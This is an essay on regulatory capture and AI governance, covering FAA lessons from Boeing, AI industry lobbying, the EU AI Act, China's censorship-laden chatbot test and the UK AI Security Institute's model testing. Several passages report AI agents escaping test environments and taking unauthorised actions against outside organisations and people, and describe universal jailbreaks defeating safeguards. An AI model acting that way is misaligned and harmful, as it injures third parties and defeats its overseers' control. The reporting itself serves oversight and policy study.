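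In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the laws that Congress has passed, and aviation law puts safety first. Until 1996 the law also required the FAA to promote the industry, much as Congress had once required the Atomic Energy Commission to promote nuclear power. Policy clearly fell short of the safety goal, as the FAA certified an aircraft that a single broken sensor could crash. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee answered that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair.

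The third part is harder to prove. Boeing clearly played down MCAS on purpose, but a company can deceive an agency that does not serve it. If the FAA had been fully on Boeing's side, Boeing would have had less reason to hide anything. A shortage of staff and expertise explains this part better. A team of foreign and American regulators reviewed the certification in 2019 and found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

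Other episodes fit capture better. FAA specialists objected to how Boeing protected the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, and to its removal of some lightning protection from the 787's wings. FAA managers overruled them both times. The agency had expert advice, so a lack of expertise cannot explain these decisions. The industry had also lobbied for a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back work it had delegated. President Trump signed it on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The law meets the third test well, but it came 19 months after the FAA certified the MAX, so it cannot have caused that failure.

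The evidence supports a charge of weak, corrosive capture in the FAA's general dealings with Boeing. In the approval of MCAS, it points more to Boeing deceiving an agency that had given up much of its ability to check the company's work. The two problems reinforced each other, since letting Boeing do the checking saved Congress money and gave Boeing more freedom.

### Delegation after 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The law still lets company employees act on the FAA's behalf, but it made this delegation harder to abuse by having the FAA approve each of them and by penalizing companies that put pressure on them.

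The law Congress passed in 2020 after the two MAX crashes dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, but the next serious failure happened in a factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, and nobody had put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and found that the FAA had failed to deal with repeated problems of this kind. The FAA's administrator admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork. The agency capped production at 38 MAX aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factory.

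Since 2019 the FAA had also done the final check on each new MAX itself. In September 2025 it gave part of this work back to Boeing, and the two began to issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line. That is a sensible use of scarce staff if the inspectors do go there, because the missing bolts were a production fault that a final check had not caught. Earlier that month the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, including pressure on a Boeing employee who acted on the FAA's behalf, a practice Congress had tried to end in 2020.

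AI regulators are likely to have a worse version of the FAA's staffing problem. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel points out that companies pay specialists more than governments can, and that each way of borrowing expertise has a drawback. Staff on loan from companies, for example, bring conflicts of interest along with their knowledge.

### What experts fear and what newspapers report

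Capture is harder to test for in AI policy, because people disagree about what the rules are for. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, mostly American, in January and February 2024 and asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. The experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. These experts could therefore disagree about whether a rule that gives up some fairness or privacy for innovation is capture or good policy.

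Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies set the agenda by shaping which questions officials consider, for instance by arguing that any regulation would let China win. Some companies also steer talks towards technical detail, where they know far more than anyone in government. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing against the military using the military's own statistics. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through universities in ten, and companies withholding information in nine.

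These numbers show little beyond what informed people were worried about in early 2024. The interviewer gave the experts a list of possible channels to choose from, which probably raised the counts. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops such models, and only two had worked in Congress. Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) concludes that governments should treat regulatory capture as an emergency. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

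The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Twenty-five came from a collection that the researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared articles and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The gap may exist because Reuters reports less about lobbying, but either way the study can't measure how common lobbying is.

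The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes exaggerating what AI can do, complaining of unfair rules, and disregarding existing laws; the last of these alone appeared in about one article in six. A company that breaks copyright law has not captured its regulator unless officials let it off because of its influence. Birhane and colleagues warn that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it can't establish that capture has occurred.

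### Who brings evidence to regulators

Public comments leave a better record, because federal agencies publish them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of 13,698. They used an AI model to extract every source the commenters cited, then compared groups, adjusting for comment length.

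| Commenter | Citations, relative to businesses | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments of what Wagner has called "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. A few organisations did rely heavily on their own work. 38 commenters, from universities and civil society as well as business, accounted for 55 percent of all citations to commenters' own organisations.

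This doesn't clear the industry. A citation count measures neither the quality of the evidence nor its effect on officials, and many of the 40 proposals never led to a rule. The business group includes companies of every kind, not just AI developers. A firm that can meet officials in private may have less need to write a well-sourced letter. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on other agencies' final rules. If that also holds for AI, companies are getting more influence with less evidence, which would be worse than information capture.

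### Do AI companies want rules or no rules?

The most popular theory is that leading AI companies ask for regulation to shut out smaller rivals. The usual evidence is OpenAI's 2023 request for a licensing agency. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a more general argument. Like Stigler, he expects large firms to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench the companies already in the market. He would rely on general laws against fraud and harm instead. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

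Ball thinks technology companies seldom seek regulatory barriers to competitors. He argues that large firms have more often found ways to profit from existing rules, as Amazon did with antitrust law. He still expects officials to defer to companies that know more than they do. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none. Only three raised effects on competition, and one said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars.

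What companies have done since 2023 mostly supports Ball. In May 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Anthropic supported a California law on AI safety that year, but the law's heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so it costs a start-up very little. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would have asked for rules that weigh most on small developers. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency fits the entrenchment theory better, but OpenAI dropped it, and no such agency exists.

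Corrosive capture is the greater danger. In the closing chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter wrote that the old picture of firms buying barriers to entry fit the world less and less well. One method of corrosive capture they describe is pre-emption, in which federal officials cancel stricter state rules. Large technology companies supported a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order could not repeal them, although Birhane and colleagues describe it as a ban on state regulation. It moved policy towards what much of the industry wanted, but nobody has shown that the industry caused this, and the White House had its own reasons for wanting one national policy.

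The companies and their investors have also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It wants light national rules in place of state ones, and the first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Meta committed about $65 million to its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

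These sums are evidence of action and intent, usually the hardest things to document. They don't show that the money changed any rule. The industry is spending on both sides, but the money for lighter rules came to more than nine times Anthropic's contribution. If Congress does override the state laws, investigators will have much better evidence of what the industry tried to do than they had in the FAA's case.

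## AI rules in the European Union and China

The European Union and China had both made binding AI rules while AI companies in the United States were still spending money to influence whether the country would have national rules. China's rules for chatbots took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The EU's took effect almost three years after the release, and its officials could not punish violations for another year.

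| Step | EU | Months since ChatGPT | China | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft that covers chatbots | June 2023 | 6 | April 2023 | 4 |
| Final text settled | December 2023 | 12 | July 2023 | 7 |
| Detailed guide to compliance | July 2025 | 31 | February 2024 | 15 |
| Companies must comply | August 2025 | 32 | August 2023 | 8 |
| Officials can punish breaches | August 2026 | 44 | August 2023 | 8 |

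### Europe's missing standards

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. The Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine bans. Most AI systems face few or no duties.

The high-risk rules were the core of the original law, and they have been delayed the most. The Act states them in general terms, such as requiring that a system be accurate and that people be able to oversee it. Technical standards are supposed to turn these into requirements an engineer can check, and the Act presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the law.

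The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, traces the delay in writing standards for the Act. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

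In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk duties due on 2 August 2026 will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as toys and lifts will start on 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the rules. The reasons given in the amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, are the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

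The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and about eight months to delay part of it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed something close to what they wanted. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a reason to suspect capture but not proof of it, because the standards really were late and nobody could have followed them.

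The Omnibus also tightened some rules. It banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the Commission more control over products that AI model makers build on their own models. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and that the Omnibus made cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time.

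A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, so each month of postponement exempts more systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards bodies are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

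### Rules added for chatbots

The EU's AI Act is organised around uses of AI, which did not suit general-purpose models, so after ChatGPT legislators added a separate chapter for them, which the Commission enforces. All makers of these models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

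The addition was quick by the EU's standards, but it left a gap. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, the finished products that the original proposal covered. The definition covers death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that "property" seems to mean physical objects. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without damaging anything physical, the break-in might therefore not count as a serious incident.

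The Commission's guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. It is also unclear whether a company must report an incident involving a model it uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI told the Commission about this but not about an earlier incident in May. Legislators could have prevented some of this doubt by rewriting one definition in 2023.

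### The code and the threshold

Two devices are supposed to keep the Act's chapter on models up to date. The first is a code of practice that spells out how a company can meet its duties. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the code appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. According to the news site Arab48, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign.

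A code is much easier to rewrite than a law. But signing is voluntary, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following an official standard does. The Commission has not yet asked anyone to write official standards for models. It promises signatories "increased trust" and enforcement that concentrates on whether they keep to the code. Companies also had a good deal of access to the drafting process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in April 2025 that model makers had attended workshops with the code's drafters while civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak.

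The second device is a threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute is a useful measure because a company knows it before release and because it used to track a model's ability fairly well.

Reasoning models weaken that link through the extra training that Ball described, and also through how they answer. They work through a problem in many intermediate steps, and the additional computing on each question makes them better. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offers a rule of thumb in which every tenfold increase in the computing spent on an answer adds 0.7 to the power of ten for training compute.

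Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and then lets it use 10,000 times the usual computing per answer. Ord's rule gives

24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8,

so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, about 60 times the threshold. A 27-fold increase per answer would be enough to match a model trained exactly at the threshold. Ord adds that the extra computing helps most on problems whose answers one can check, such as mathematics and programming, and that the gains from many methods level off. When he was writing, companies were raising that ceiling quickly.

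The law covers part of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes a passage in the Act's preamble that counts all computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The long training that teaches a model to reason should therefore count, but the computing that customers use afterwards does not. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the American and British equivalents do not address it either, and concluded that such thresholds are useful for a first screening but not sufficient on their own.

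The threshold also covers too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models were above 10^25 in April 2025, and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. Most of these will be far behind the frontier by then.

The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, which makes it easier to update than the Delaney Clause. It had not done so by September 2026, when the figure in Ansari's list was still 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it regularly. That would exclude many ordinary models, but more reasoning models would also fall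 below the threshold. Regulators would still have no independent way to verify the compute that a company reports.

The Commission already has a better tool than a compute threshold. It can designate any model as a systemic risk, whatever its training compute, for instance after an alert from its panel of 60 scientific experts. But this requires people who can judge a model's abilities, a difficulty the threshold was meant to avoid.

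### The AI Office

The people who would do this are employed by the European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and test them, require changes, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales. The detailed rules on how a company must provide access, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, took effect on 10 August.

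For a year, until August 2026, the EU could only ask AI companies for access to their models. This mattered in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the weakness in HAWK, only to selected partners. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, although it has no power to compel anyone. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model without being asked.

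The Commission then moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to makers of the most advanced models, about safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By early December the Commission had sent only requests for information, but it was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Newsit's account of a Bloomberg report.

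The office's main constraint is staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that shortly before the powers began, the office had 140 people, 40 of them working on AI safety. Many of the others promote European AI research and the use of AI by business, so the office both promotes and regulates AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power, though to a lesser degree. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030.

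More staff would not solve the problem of finding out about incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in November 2026 that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

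### China's draft and its revision

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. It could work quickly because it had just finished related rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and already kept a register of algorithms. It had also censored websites for years and was extending that system to chatbots.

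The draft required chatbot output to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. No company could have met the accuracy requirement, because chatbots make things up. Chinese lawyers and companies objected. In July, the CAC and six other agencies issued a softer text, the Interim Measures, which called for effective steps to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month limit and the specific fines, and exempted research and companies' internal use. The measures took effect on 15 August.

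In China, a service that can influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly any public chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register before it opens. Baidu's Ernie Bot and several rivals opened to the public on 31 August 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. This system is closer to the FDA's approval of drugs than any EU rule on AI is, because a company can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval.

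### The test and its political questions

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published the test that companies must pass. It lists 31 risks and requires each company to write its own banks of questions and update them at least monthly. The company then draws questions at random and scores its model's answers.

| Questions | Size of bank, at least | Drawn for the test, at least | Pass mark |
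|---|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Ones the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Ones the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

In a sample of 300, the model may answer at most 15 forbidden questions and refuse at most 15 permitted ones.

The first group of risks in the list is violations of "core socialist values". It includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which most countries would want a chatbot to avoid promoting, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. A single score covers the whole group, so to pass, a company must screen out political dissent as well as terrorism.

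A company cannot pass the third test by making its model refuse all questions about China. The permitted questions must cover the country's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so the model has to discuss politics in terms that officials accept.

Officials also test models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, to models from large companies and start-ups. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months. So although China issues rules quickly, a company can still wait months for a decision.

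China's Interim Measures include the protection of socialist values among their requirements, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was a censor before it regulated AI. Its censorship of AI is therefore not a diversion of a safety power, but it does mean that the Chinese safety test partly measures political loyalty.

### How much the models censor

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics and published the results in early 2026. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent. The models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

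This does not prove that the test caused the refusals. Chinese models are trained partly on text from the censored Chinese internet, and could learn to avoid the same topics without anyone intending it. But Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English. If the training text were the whole explanation, the language of the question would probably matter more.

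Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, and the downloaded copies are censored too. In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre found that downloaded versions of DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not a neutral judge, but its finding agrees with that of Pan and Xu.

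### New Chinese rules in 2025 and 2026

China has continued to issue narrow rules instead of one large AI law. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. On 1 November 2025, a revised version of the 2024 test became a national standard. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for better monitoring of its risks, but in very general terms.

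In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI companions, which imitate a human personality. The draft would require providers to remind users after two hours to take a break, and to bring in a person when a user talks about suicide. The CAC published it while American courts were still dealing with lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had used such services.

Chinese rules contain much less on the dangers covered by the EU's chapter on advanced models. The 2024 test told developers to pay attention to risks such as a model deceiving people or copying itself, but set no pass mark for them. A government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI at more length, but it is voluntary. The Interim Measures exempt research, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory's own test.

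### Evidence on risk

Nobody has shown that either system has made AI less dangerous, though officials can point to enforcement activity. The CAC said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The effect on safety cannot be determined without knowing how much harmful content remained or how much of the removed content was political.

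There is some evidence that the Chinese test misses ordinary dangers. The American centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. A model can refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions asked directly and still answer many of them when they are disguised. The centre tested the downloadable model without the extra filters a company can add to its own service, so the figure probably overstates the danger to users of DeepSeek's app.

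It is too early to judge the EU's AI Act, partly because models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025. The code of practice asks for such plans, but it accounts for only some of them, because several companies had written theirs before it existed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, yet in 2026 AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. It is unclear whether there would have been more such break-ins without the Act.

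### Legitimacy and revision

The EU's defenders would say that its process was slow because many people had a say in it. An elected Parliament and 27 governments agreed the text, the drafts were public, and a company that thinks the Commission has misread the law can go to court. The defenders would add that companies can plan years ahead because they know what the rules will be. That argument weakened in 2026, when companies that had prepared for the high-risk deadline learned only weeks beforehand that it had been postponed, and those that had waited lost nothing.

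China's defenders can point out that in the spring and summer of 2023 the CAC published an unworkable draft, heard objections and fixed its worst problems in three months. Calling the resulting rules "interim" and having a committee update the test are close to what Collingridge recommended. The EU had more than three months to produce its standards and missed the first deadline.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) corrected mistakes in its rules after complaints from companies that wanted to sell chatbots. Users who get no answer about the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square have no comparable way to object. The Chinese system quickly revises rules that cost industry money, but there is no sign that it would revise a rule because the rule hides the truth.

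## The UK AI Security Institute and outside assessors at AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot fine a company, demand its documents or stop it releasing a model, and it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. AISI still published results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. The European Commission could not get access to the model. Since autumn 2026, two of the companies that give AISI access have also let private evaluators work inside their offices.

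AISI began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Sunak announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park that November, a year after ChatGPT came out. AISI says that by February 2024 it had started testing models before their release. This was 18 months before the EU's duties for the makers of such models began to apply. The government could move quickly because it set up AISI inside a ministry without passing a law, which is also why AISI has no legal powers.

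In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That autumn a former head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. The narrower remit suits a testing body, because a model's ability to break into a network is easier to test than its fairness. The closeness to GCHQ is more awkward, because GCHQ, like the NSA, both breaks into foreign systems and advises on defending domestic ones, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

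### Money and staff

AISI spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year $10 million loan. AISI's £66 million was then worth about $88 million, or 5.9 times as much. If the loan is left out, the ratio is closer to nine. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

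The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000, and many turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. The institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic. After joining, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, and Anthropic's value has since risen more than two-hundredfold.

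### What a pre-deployment test involves

A company gives AISI a finished or nearly finished model days or weeks before release. The testers then try to answer two questions, and need a different version of the model for each.

Testers ask the company to switch off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In 2023 AISI mostly asked chatbots questions. It then moved to "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden in a computer system, and later to simulations of whole company networks. The testers run each task several times, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. They also decide how much computing to pay for. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*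 (2026).

The testers check how well the safeguards work by leaving them on and trying to get past them. A method of getting past them is called a jailbreak, and a "universal" jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request. In spring 2026, the team that tests OpenAI's models needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of the newest ChatGPT. The team reports what it finds to OpenAI, which tries to fix the problem and tells the team what it did.

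AISI's testers do not learn how companies train their models, so they can show that a model is dangerous but know little about why. They also know little about how the company uses the model internally before release.

### Flaws found and fixed

The best evidence that this work is useful comes from the companies' own system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. In 2025, however, CAISI discovered two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could defeat its protections in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

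AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to an account of the system card by the security firm Penligent. OpenAI said it had reproduced and blocked the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones if it kept looking. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. OpenAI is reporting on its own repairs, though AISI can try the old methods again on the next model.

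There is no documented case of AISI's findings delaying a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 knowing that testers had got past its safeguards in every round. The White House held that model back for a time, but CAISI had little to do with the decision. Anthropic decided by itself not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. So far, AISI has got particular flaws fixed, while others have decided when models are released.

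### How long the tests lasted

AISI's simulated networks give an unusually direct measure of how fast an overseer has to move. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small, poorly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. By May the best model had completed both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

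AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that a security firm helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

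| Results published | Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Best model tested | 6 of 10 | |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Best model tested | 3 of 10 | |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
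| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every run that finished. A technical fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs. The runs are few, but there are enough to show a real change. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

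The result overstates the danger in some respects, because the company's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error started the models further inside it than AISI had intended. It may also understate the danger, because AISI thinks the models can do more than the test required. Once a model passes a test every time, the test cannot measure how much better the next model is. Less than eight months after a model first beat AISI's easiest network, the institute had no harder network left to test with.

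The results were still useful to defenders. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This warning could have come sooner. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within about a week, and the public learned the result about two weeks later.

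### A test that reached real people

Testing dangerous abilities is itself risky. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 in which AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models. AISI had switched off the companies' filters and given the agents access to the open internet. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them.

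The behaviour started on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. The most serious attempt failed because a member of the public was careful. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough, an example of the pacing problem in a body created to deal with it. It has since tightened internet access and begun adding live monitoring, and it planned to have METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, review the incident.

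### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has also taken on a new kind of role at Anthropic, which announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally and has Anthropic among its investors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask an organisation to delay its report.

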